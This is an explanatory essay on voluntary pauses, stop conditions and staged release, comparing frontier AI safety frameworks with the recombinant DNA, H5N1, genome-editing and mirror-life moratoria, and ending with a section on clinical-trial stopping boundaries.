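# Voluntary pauses, stop conditions and staged release in risky research and AI development

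## What a voluntary threshold consists of

A voluntary threshold is a limit that a researcher, a research community or a company sets on its own work without being legally required to. People set such limits when they think their work could do serious harm and no regulator has yet acted. Biologists held back some recombinant DNA experiments, in which genetic material from different organisms is joined, in the 1970s, and some work on the H5N1 bird flu virus in 2012. AI developers adopted the practice in 2023. By December 2025, twelve had published safety frameworks, policies that specify which model abilities would be dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Most of these policies concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,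 found that nine of the twelve include conditions for withholding a model from users and eight include conditions for halting its development.

### Pauses, stop conditions and staged release

A time-limited pause is a halt to a named kind of work for a stated period or until a stated event. For example, a group of virologists might agree not to do transmission experiments with one flu strain for sixty days. The halt begins at once, whether or not anyone has found anything alarming.

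A stop condition is an observable result, written down before the work begins, that requires the people doing the work to stop. The same virologists might write into their protocol that they will end the experiment if the infection spreads from one cage of ferrets to the next, and will otherwise run it to its planned end.

Staged release means making a result or a model available in steps, to more people or with more capability each time. A developer might give a new model to fifty security firms in May, to paying customers in July and to everyone in September, while continuing its own work throughout.

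The devices are easy to combine. Meeting a stop condition starts a pause, and the pause needs an exit condition that states what must be true before the work may resume. A waiting period is similar to a pause and sets a fixed minimum time between finishing one step and starting the next. The AI developer Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

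*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out a conditional form that many AI safety frameworks use. If a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it delays deployment or development until they are ready. The level of dangerous ability that triggers this requirement is called a capability threshold. Karnofsky's example is a model that could advise a malicious person with no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, well enough to give them a substantial chance (say, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can meet neither condition should not even keep the model. A developer that has both safeguards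 ready does not have to stop, which is easy to miss when a company announces that it has "committed to pause".

### Where a limit can sit in the making of an AI model

Developers make a frontier model in stages, and a limit at one stage may not restrict the others. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in pretraining the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, stored as a very large set of numbers called weights, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

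The developer then refines the base model. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers questions or attempts tasks and the training process rewards good results and penalises bad ones. Between rounds of refinement, the developer runs evaluations to test what the model can do, including anything dangerous. The developer may then use the model internally, where staff can have it write code or help build its successor. Public release comes last. Developers usually keep the weights and give customers access through a website or a programming interface, but some publish the weights for anyone to download, after which they cannot recall the model.

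| Where the limit applies | What stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Work on the next base model | Refining and selling existing models |
| Reinforcement learning | Further gains in skill for a model that already exists | Pretraining of the next model; use of the current version |
| Evaluation | Tests that are themselves risky, such as attacks on a live network | Training and use, with less knowledge of what the model can do |
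| Internal use | Work by staff with the model, including research on its successor | Training, testing and storage of weights that a thief could copy |
| Public release | Access for outsiders | Everything inside the company |

Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, so a pause on pretraining alone restrains less than it used to. Release limits protect the public from misuse by customers, but they don't prevent theft of the model or harm it causes while the company's own staff are using it.

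A developer usually learns of a dangerous ability from an evaluation, after the model has already acquired it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) therefore criticizes a policy that halts development only once a model has passed the critical threshold, because the model may be dangerous during training, before anybody has detected the ability.

### The seven parts of a limit

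Every limit has seven parts, even if some are unwritten. If the text leaves one out, someone has to decide it later, usually the people whose work the limit would restrict. The company policies that METR quotes, as they stood in late 2025, differ in how they handle these parts.

1. The work covered. OpenAI's framework extended to every frontier model that the company planned to offer outside, but to agents used only inside the company when they were a substantial advance on the frontier.
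2. The trigger, meaning the date or observation that brings the limit into force. xAI used a number: it would deploy a system only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Microsoft graded its models by description, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift". Tests can miss abilities that better prompting or tools would bring out, so Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with the duty falling due when tests show the ability to be near.
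3. The action required. Anthropic's policy distinguished between replacing a deployed model with a weaker one, pausing a training run and deleting weights. NVIDIA promised "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".
4. The clock: how often somebody checks the trigger, how soon the action must follow and how long it lasts. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test its systems every three months, and sooner if performance had grown sixfold.
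5. The exit condition. OpenAI would halt development at its highest risk level until it had "specified" adequate safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a clause of this form a score of 50 percent, because a company can specify safeguards without showing that they work.
6. The person who judges. At OpenAI the chief executive, or somebody the chief executive names, took the final decision and could accept whatever risk remained; an internal group only advised. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.
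7. What outsiders can see. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of whether developers keep to their frameworks, partly because the companies publish little and no standard audit exists.

The exit condition can be a fixed date or a development such as progress in safety research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this choice for treaties between states. A date is easy to verify, but it arrives whether or not the danger has passed, and developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the interval preparing to speed up. Progress in safety research tracks the danger more closely, but the parties can argue for months about whether they have made enough. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed in the paper has specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. A company setting its own limit faces the same choice, with the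 added difficulty that it usually also decides whether the condition has been met.

### One limit written twice

Take an invented AI developer, Larkfield, whose models are becoming good at breaking into computer networks. Its policy has one sentence on the subject:

> If our models develop dangerous cyber capabilities, we will pause as needed until appropriate safeguards are in place.

In March a new model, still in reinforcement learning, breaks into six of twenty simulated company networks without human help. Larkfield's managers can decide that simulated networks are easier than real ones, so the capability is not yet dangerous, or they can accept that it is dangerous and choose what to pause. They delay the public launch by nine days, but let the training continue and keep using the model to work on code for its successor. An engineer adds a filter. The chief executive, who has promised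 investors a spring launch, judges the filter appropriate, and the model goes on sale. Larkfield has broken none of its commitments, and nobody outside the company hears about the test or the pause.

Now suppose that the policy had read:

> This limit covers the training, internal use and release of every model we begin training after 1 January. Every two weeks an outside institute tests each model on twenty simulated company networks. If the model breaks into three or more without human help, we stop its training within 24 hours and withdraw it from all staff except the safety team. The halt lasts at least 30 days. After that, work may resume once five testers from the institute have had ten working days to try to get the model past its safeguards and into any of the networks, and have failed. The institute's head of testing judges both results. We publish the score and the date of the halt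 within a week, and the testers' report before work resumes.

The March result now stops training within a day and takes the model away from the team building its successor. The policy no longer allows a nine-day pause or a decision based on the chief executive's opinion of the filter. Larkfield can still break or rewrite this promise, but the institute would know, and anyone who had read the policy could ask why no score had appeared.

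A precise threshold also has drawbacks. Three networks out of twenty is an arbitrary line, and the simulations may be a poor guide to real attacks, so a harmless model could cross the line while a dangerous one stays under it. Microsoft defends its descriptive thresholds as offering flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still changing, and Karnofsky expects that many current tests could look ill-conceived in another year or two. This is a good argument for revising the number on a fixed schedule, but a much weaker one for leaving out the judge, the deadline or the publication date, since Larkfield can settle those without knowing more about how to measure a model.

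### What "voluntary" means

A developer or scientist who breaks a purely voluntary limit breaks no law but may still face consequences. A funder may refuse the next grant, and a journal may decline the paper. Employees may resign or go to the press, customers may look for another supplier, and investors may sell. Customers and investors can also press a developer to break the limit, because a pause delays new models and the revenue from them. Anthropic, which The Straits Times reports went public in November 2026, now has public shareholders to consider when it delays a model.

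A threshold can also be partly voluntary and partly compulsory. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The developer must describe the thresholds it uses, but the law does not set them. A company may therefore be free to choose a lenient limit but legally required to comply with the one it has published. It can usually change the text, too, since all twelve policies in METR's comparison provide for updates. In such a case, the content of the commitment remains voluntary, and most of the seven parts concern that content.

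### The competitive problem

A developer that halts a training run keeps paying for staff and chips, sells its model later and may lose customers for good, while the reduction in risk benefits everyone, including rivals that gave up nothing. If a competitor reaches the same dangerous capability three months later and releases it without safeguards, the pause has only delayed the danger by three months. Bengio and colleagues describe this pressure between companies, where delay for extra testing can hand market share to less cautious firms, and between countries that see AI as a strategic asset. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, does not expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape, or competitor, clause that lets a developer relax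 its own limit if a rival proceeds without a comparable one. How serious this problem is depends partly on the follower lag, the time by which the next developer trails the leader in a given capability. A leader can pause for a month and stay ahead if the lag is a year, but not if it is a week. Researchers use formal models of racing to work out when stopping is still worthwhile.

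## Pausing experiments for a fixed time in biology

The pauses in biology are probably the best evidence on whether people keep to a limit that no law imposes. No one is known to have broken the recombinant DNA pause of 1974 or the bird flu pause of 2012. Scientists also appealed against editing the genes of future children, but in 2018 a researcher in China announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited.

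### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the biochemist Paul Berg at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacterium might carry a cancer-causing gene from the laboratory into the population, and he urged Berg to stop the work. Mertz gave up the experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he also agreed to wait.

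One laboratory's restraint achieved little once others had the technique. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had shown that bacteria would copy and use genes spliced into them, and other researchers soon asked for the materials. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up two years earlier. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy gave the problem to a committee led by Berg.

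The committee called for the pause in July 1974 in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter with eleven signatories. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Researchers could still put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, but the committee asked them to weigh such plans carefully.

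The letter set no end date for the pause, which was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. The committee did not say who would judge whether either had happened, but it called for an international meeting early the next year, which in practice gave the pause a deadline. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. The signatories admitted that they had few data and were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They accepted that scientists would have to postpone, and perhaps abandon, some worthwhile experiments.

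Preparations for the meeting took the next seven months. Three working groups sorted experiments by risk: one for plasmids (small loops of bacterial DNA), one for animal viruses and one for the DNA of animals and other higher organisms. In Britain, a committee under Eric Ashby reported in January 1975 and was optimistic that suitable containment could control the hazards.

Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) cites an interview with Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich. A colleague had told him that the Americans were running a "closed shop": they had the first interesting results, would probably keep exploring them, and were using the pause to keep others away from the technique. Weissmann did not vouch for this claim. In November 1974, four months into the pause, Stanford applied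 for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The application did not break the pause, which applied to experiments, but it meant that Stanford was seeking commercial rights while its own scientists were telling everyone else to go slowly. Yi reports that Berg worried that publicity about the patent would derail the safety discussions.

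The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 participants, nearly a third of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended. The biologist David Baltimore told the opening session that the meeting would not discuss the genetic engineering of humans or military uses. The organisers had also considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the technology and who would benefit, but decided against it. Historians have criticised the narrow agenda ever since, though it must have made agreement easier in a meeting of three and a half days. The participants also had reason to agree because, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they felt strongly that if they did not find a way forward, others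 would probably choose one for them.

Participants at the Asilomar conference decided, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA research should resume under graded rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment and the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

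| Level | Expected hazard | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but no sign that it would be more harmful or harder to treat | Access for laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | A real chance of disease or ecological damage | Gloves, negative air pressure, and host organisms that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
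| High | Possibly severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and rigorously tested host organisms |

The pause ended for some experiments sooner than for others. Researchers could immediately join certain well-understood pieces of viral DNA to bacterial DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory. For most other animal-virus work they needed specially weakened bacteria, which biologists were still developing. The participants deferred a few experiments altogether, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and growing any culture of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product. The deferred experiments included work that the 1974 letter had not named, which suggests that the participants had used the pause to think about the risks and not just about how to end it.

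NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976, with four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines could be amended, and between 1977 and 1982 NIH exempted most experiments as no evidence of harm appeared.

The pause "was universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The committee had arranged no inspections, so this can only mean that nobody found a breach. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, did breach the later guidelines in January 1977, when he began to clone the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that he wrongly believed NIH had cleared for use. His group discovered the mistake on 4 February and kept working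 with the clones for some weeks before destroying them. By that time several groups were racing to clone insulin, and Boyer had co-founded the company Genentech to make hormones in bacteria. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech lawfully avoided the guidelines by paying chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. The guidelines dealt with the danger of putting unknown fragments of natural DNA into bacteria, so they did not cover the artificial gene, which was arguably also safer. NIH could require compliance only from institutions that took its money, so the guidelines were voluntary for privately funded laboratories.

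### H5N1 influenza, 2012 to 2013

By early 2012, doctors had identified only about 600 human cases of H5N1 bird flu, mostly in people who had handled poultry, but about 60 percent of those patients had died. The virus did not pass readily from person to person, but two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which react to flu much as humans do. In December 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the teams' two papers without the details that would help someone misuse the work. The board had no legal power over the journals, but the journals and both teams agreed, on condition that somebody set up a way to pass the missing details to legitimate researchers.

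On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on some H5N1 research. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reports that they agreed not to do research leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or experiments with live H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue, and so could publication, since the statement did not mention it, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) pointed out.

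The researchers chose a short period because they disliked the idea of an open-ended halt, according to Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases. He called 60 days reasonable "as a start". Michael Osterholm, a member of the biosecurity board, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Scientists call moratorium on study of deadly bird flu*, that expecting a settlement in that time was optimistic, and it did take longer. Luiggi reports in *Extended H5N1 Moratorium?* that the World Health Organization (WHO) helped prolong the pause. Fauci recommended to a US Senate committee that researchers respect an extension, but said its length was still in question.

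In March 2012 the biosecurity board reversed its position and recommended publishing revised versions of the two disputed papers in full. The vote was unanimous for Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them in May and June, while the experiments were still paused. The pause temporarily lowered the risk of a laboratory accident, but it did not keep the method from someone who wanted to misuse it.

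In January 2013, a year after announcing the pause, 40 scientists declared it over. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) argued that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They said that only researchers with approval from their governments and institutions should resume. They asked for enhanced biosafety level 3 laboratories but accepted that some countries might require level 4, the strictest grade. Work was not to resume where authorities had not yet decided on conditions, which excluded the United States and US-funded research abroad.

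This last term meant that only part of Fouchier's programme could restart at first. He told reporters that the part without NIH money would restart within weeks, according to CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013). Kawaoka had to wait for the US guidelines, which the US health department issued on 21 February. The guidelines required any proposal to make H5N1 spread through the air among mammals to be reviewed at a level above the agency funding it, and set seven criteria. For example, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, and researchers had to have no less risky way of answering the same question.

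### Was the H5N1 pause meant to reassure or to listen?

Some critics saw the H5N1 pause as a communication exercise, meant to calm people until the work could restart. The wording of the announcement gave this view some support. The signatories wanted time "to clearly explain the benefits of this important research" and hoped to "assure" the public that the viruses were being handled safely. If the benefits were already settled, the public had little to contribute. The main US consultation, a two-day workshop in December 2012, had 73 speakers, moderators and panelists on its preliminary agenda, which left little time for the audience to press a point.

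Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, complained to CIDRAP News that handpicked panelists had dominated the year's meetings, that many of the scientists and funders there had a stake in the work, and that WHO and NIH had never held the broader, Asilomar-style discussion they had promised. Nobody had done an independent assessment of the risks and benefits. A *Nature* editorial accepted that such an assessment was still missing, but said the year had brought closer scrutiny of the claimed benefits and better explanations of safety measures.

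The researchers replied that they had done what they set out to do. Fouchier and colleagues pointed to publications and meetings on the benefits, new WHO advice on laboratory safety, and reviews by the authorities in several countries. They also argued that waiting was risky because H5N1 continued to evolve in nature and might naturally become able to spread among mammals. Fouchier added that the controversy had started a wider discussion of research that people could use for good or ill. Richard Webby, another signatory, concluded that scientists should discuss the importance of such work earlier, saying, "That's our job, to highlight the benefits".

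That reply addresses the charge that nothing happened during the year, but hardly addresses whose views were heard, and Webby comes close to conceding the critics' point in the lesson he draws. The exit condition was weak from the start. The signatories had paused to allow time for explanation and review, so they could end the pause by saying that both had taken place, and they also judged whether this was true. An independent assessment of the risks would have been a harder condition to meet, but they had never promised one.

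### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that the resulting child can pass the change on. According to *Trust in Science*, the debate over it began much as the one over recombinant DNA had, with informal talks among scientists that led to a published call for restraint and then to a larger conference. Berg and Baltimore, who had also taken part in the recombinant DNA debate, both signed an article in *Science* in March 2015 that urged colleagues to strongly discourage any attempt to use the technique to make a baby. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said that such use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed that it was appropriate.

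The 2015 statement was weaker than the 1974 letter, whose signers could do the experiments themselves and promised to stop. In 2015, prominent scientists told others what would be irresponsible, but set no date for deciding whether the conditions had been met.

He Jiankui, a researcher at a university in Shenzhen, went ahead and edited human embryos to make them resistant to HIV. In November 2018 he announced in online videos that twin girls had been born from the edited embryos. Some scientists abroad had known of his plans but had not made them public. Chinese investigators concluded in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself and deliberately evaded supervision, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

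In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, proposed in *Nature* that every nation voluntarily pledge to allow no births from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a nation could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and allowed perhaps two years for international discussion, openly assessed whether the use was justified, and established that its own society broadly supported it. Laboratory research on embryos could continue as long as nobody started a pregnancy, and so could the editing of cells in existing patients. The 2015 statements had lacked such a plan. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, by contrast with the proposed pause, has no expiry date.

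Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of the CRISPR editing method, was among those who preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she said would be indefinite and would offer no path towards responsible use. The proposal did include a path and a suggested length of five years, but people might have doubted that it would end on time, because an earlier 60-day pause had lasted a year. Other opponents noted that many countries already prohibited the practice, and argued that a man who had hidden his work from the authorities would also have hidden it under a moratorium.

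The second point is right about He but does not quite refute the proposal, which was aimed at governments. A pledge would have committed each government to making its clinics comply, and a colleague who knew of a secret pregnancy could more easily have recognized it as a violation and reported it. Governments did not adopt the proposal as a common rule. National academies in the United States and Britain instead backed an international commission, which concluded in 2020 that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could make precise changes reliably and without unwanted ones. In May 2025, two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry alliance called for a ten-year international moratorium.

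### Mirror life

Many biological molecules occur in only one of two mirror-image forms. Proteins in every known organism use left-handed amino acids, and DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would be built from molecules of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, and in an accompanying technical report of about 300 pages, that such an organism might evade the defences of people, animals and plants, which recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules. It might also have few natural predators. An escaped mirror bacterium could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

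Nobody could make a mirror organism at the time, and the authors thought it would take at least a decade. They recommended that scientists not create one unless compelling evidence emerged that this would be safe, and that funders make clear they would not pay for the attempt. Several of the authors had been interested in building mirror cells, and the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala gave up her work towards one. The recommendation did not cover single mirror-image molecules, which chemists study as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

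In 2025 scientists, funders and policy specialists continued the discussion at conferences in Paris and Manchester. There was wide agreement on restricting the creation of a mirror organism, but much less on restricting the steps leading to it. For example, a mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would be useful for producing mirror-image drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. A limit on only the last step is easy to accept while that step is ten years away, but it doesn't specify how close to that step a laboratory may get.

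The H5N1 flu researchers paused after they had made the virus and written the papers, whereas the scientists who warned about mirror life did so before anyone had a result to protect. This probably made agreement easier. It also means that the absence of mirror bacteria in 2026 is not evidence of compliance, since nobody has yet been able to make them.

### Pauses imposed by the US government

A government can stop research it pays for without the scientists' agreement. In 2014, US government laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax samples as dead ones, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated mild flu samples with H5N1. None of these accidents involved engineering a more dangerous virus, but they raised the question of what would happen if an engineered one escaped. A group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone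 had objectively assessed the risks. Another group, which included the leaders of both H5N1 teams, answered that such research was essential and could be done safely.

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped federal funding for projects that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. According to Epstein, the pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy after a broad deliberative process. Agency heads could grant a waiver for work "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", so necessary work that could wait did not qualify.

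The government then did much of what critics had wanted during the H5N1 pause. It commissioned a risk-benefit analysis from an outside contractor, the National Academies held two international symposia, and the biosecurity board wrote recommendations, which took until May 2016. The White House published guidance in January 2017. The health department ended the pause for its own funding in December 2017, after more than three years, when it adopted a review procedure that followed the guidance. The pause stayed in force for departments that never adopted such a procedure.

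The new procedure may have missed much of the research it was meant to cover. The health department reviewed only four proposals under it in about seven years. But in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Epstein notes that either the respondents misunderstood the category or most of the research escaped review, and neither is reassuring. Each funder and institution had to judge in advance whether an experiment was likely to produce a dangerous pathogen, so people could disagree in good faith about what the rule covered.

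In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, directing agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the White House had replaced the 2024 oversight policy. The term refers to work that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible in ways that could have serious consequences for society. The order ended federal support for such research in countries of concern, including China and Iran, and violators could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. It also called for a strategy on research conducted without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

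The imposed pauses had an advantage over the voluntary ones because they applied even to scientists who thought them mistaken. They did not end any sooner, however. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, they also left out experiments that the government did not fund, which it could not stop without a new law or regulation.

### Which conditions went with compliance

Several features could explain why the pauses of 1974 and 2012 held while the appeals of 2015 did not. The limit on mirror life doesn't help explain this difference because nobody could yet break it, and the imposed pauses don't help because scientists had no choice about them.

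| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | H5N1, 2012 | Heritable editing, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable laboratories | Few, but increasing | Few, in a small number of countries | Many |
| Common funder | NIH, for most US projects | NIH, for both leading teams among others | None that He needed |
| Journals | No known part in enforcement | Agreed to withhold details, then published in full | He announced the births online |
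| Commercial stakes | Distant at first, large by 1976 | Small | Potentially large |
| Dated meeting to settle the matter | Early 1975 | None, but a 60-day clock | None |
| Known breach | None during the pause | None | Births announced in 2018 |

The funder's influence is the easiest to trace. In January 2013, Fouchier and Kawaoka both thought it was safe and important to resume their experiments. Kawaoka, who depended on US money, did not resume, and Fouchier restarted only the experiments that NIH did not fund. The science was much the same whether or not NIH funded it, so opinions about risk can't explain why only some experiments resumed. The National Library of Medicine likewise credits the success of the 1976 guidelines partly to NIH's ability to withhold support, along with scientists' sense of professional obligation, while He Jiankui had no funder that could put similar pressure on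 him.

Small commercial stakes also seem to matter, though the evidence comes from what happened after the 1974 pause. Stanford's patent application shows that some people already saw that recombinant DNA could make money, but most scientists did not, and they lost little by waiting seven months. Two years later, when there was a company in the field and a race for insulin, a laboratory at UCSF carried on for weeks after learning that it was breaking the rules. One breach is weak evidence, and Ullrich's original mistake looks honest, but the decision to continue fits the commercial explanation.

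A voluntary pause is easier to maintain when few laboratories can do the research, because the people who sign are then nearly the same as the people who could break it. The 39 flu researchers who signed included the heads of both teams that had made the transmissible viruses. In 2015 no list of signatories could have covered everyone able to edit an embryo, and one person outside the list was enough to break the norm. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to the genome editors, because almost all of them complied and their limit still failed.

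Journals did less than one might expect to prevent forbidden experiments, because they can refuse a paper only after the experiment is done, when the virus or the child already exists. The prospect of refusal takes away much of an academic's reason to do such an experiment, but only if the academic knows about it beforehand and cares about publishing. He Jiankui had another way to make his name. In the H5N1 case, the editors were willing to withhold details, but they published everything once the advisory board had changed its recommendation.

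A dated meeting did more to end a pause well than to make people keep to it. The Asilomar participants met about seven months after the letter, with proposals ready, and left with rules for what each laboratory could do. The flu researchers had a date but no meeting at which anyone had to reach a decision. The date slipped, but they still kept to the pause. For scientists considering whether to pause, a known date makes clear how long they can expect to wait, and a meeting gives those who disagree a place to argue their case outside the laboratory.

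There are only three cases, and the two successes each had several favourable conditions at once, so nobody can say which condition was necessary. The evidence is strongest for the funder's role, because that condition varied in Fouchier's laboratory while almost everything else stayed the same. Frontier AI developers are few, as the flu laboratories were, but they have no common funder to hold the others back when one pauses, and much more money is at stake.

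## Writing a stop condition before the work begins

The scientists who paused recombinant DNA and H5N1 research were already worried when they did so. A stop condition has to be written earlier, and it works well only if people who want different outcomes can agree on whether the evidence meets it. Statisticians who run clinical trials have the most practice at writing such conditions. Embryologists have the simplest one, a limit on the number of days an embryo may be grown. AI developers have to write theirs for an ability that keeps changing while they measure it.

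### Why repeated looks at the data mislead

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with an old one in 500 patients, and the doctors want to stop early if the new drug is clearly better. By the usual standard, a result is significant if two equally good drugs would produce a difference that large no more than 5 percent of the time. Testing once, at the end, therefore carries a 5 percent risk of a false positive. If the doctors instead test after every 100 patients and stop at the first significant result, they have five chances to get a false positive, which raises the overall risk above 5 percent.

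SISCER's *Interim Monitoring*, a set of lecture notes from a summer course in clinical statistics at the University of Washington, gives the total risk for equally spaced looks at the 5 percent level:

| Number of looks | Risk of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |

Five unrelated tests would carry a risk of about 23 percent. The risk here is lower because the looks share data, with the first hundred patients still in the sample at the fifth look. But it keeps rising as long as testing continues. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) puts it at 53 percent after 1,000 looks and at certainty if the looks never end, so a researcher who kept testing could eventually get a positive result for a useless drug.

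Early results are also the least stable. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial of a treatment that made no difference. With 143 patients in each group, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a statistically significant difference at the usual level. By the end, the gap was still 16 patients, but it was nowhere near significant because the groups were much larger.

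### A boundary fixed before the first patient

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at the early looks and to decide how much stronger before the trial begins. Statisticians measure the strength of a result by its z-score, which is the observed difference divided by how much it would typically vary by chance. A single test at the 5 percent level requires a z-score of 1.96. In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed requiring a z-score of *a*/√*i* at look *i*, where *a* is set to keep the total risk at 5 percent. For five equally spaced looks, *a* is 4.562, which gives the following boundary. The last column converts each score into the significance level the result must reach.

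| Look | Share of patients | z-score needed | Significance level (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.562 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.226 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.634 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.281 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.040 | 4.1% |

Suppose someone tosses a coin 500 times to test whether it is fair, and checks the count after every hundred tosses. Under the O'Brien-Fleming boundary, they stop if one side is ahead by 46 or more at any check. The required lead is the same each time, but a fair coin would almost never produce it in the first hundred tosses (73 to 27), while a lead that large after five hundred (273 to 227) is only rather unlikely. A tester who used the ordinary 5 percent level at every check would call the coin biased at 60 to 40 after the first hundred tosses, even though a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about one time in twenty.

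Stuart Pocock's boundary uses the same z-score at every look, 2.413 for five looks. This makes it easier to stop early but harder to succeed at the end, and SISCER notes that Pocock recommends against his own procedure. The Haybittle-Peto boundary requires a score of about 3 at every interim look and roughly the usual 1.96 at the final one. A trial with five looks could therefore fall short at the fourth, get slightly weaker results afterwards, and still succeed at the fifth. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary falls as steeply as possible without allowing this.

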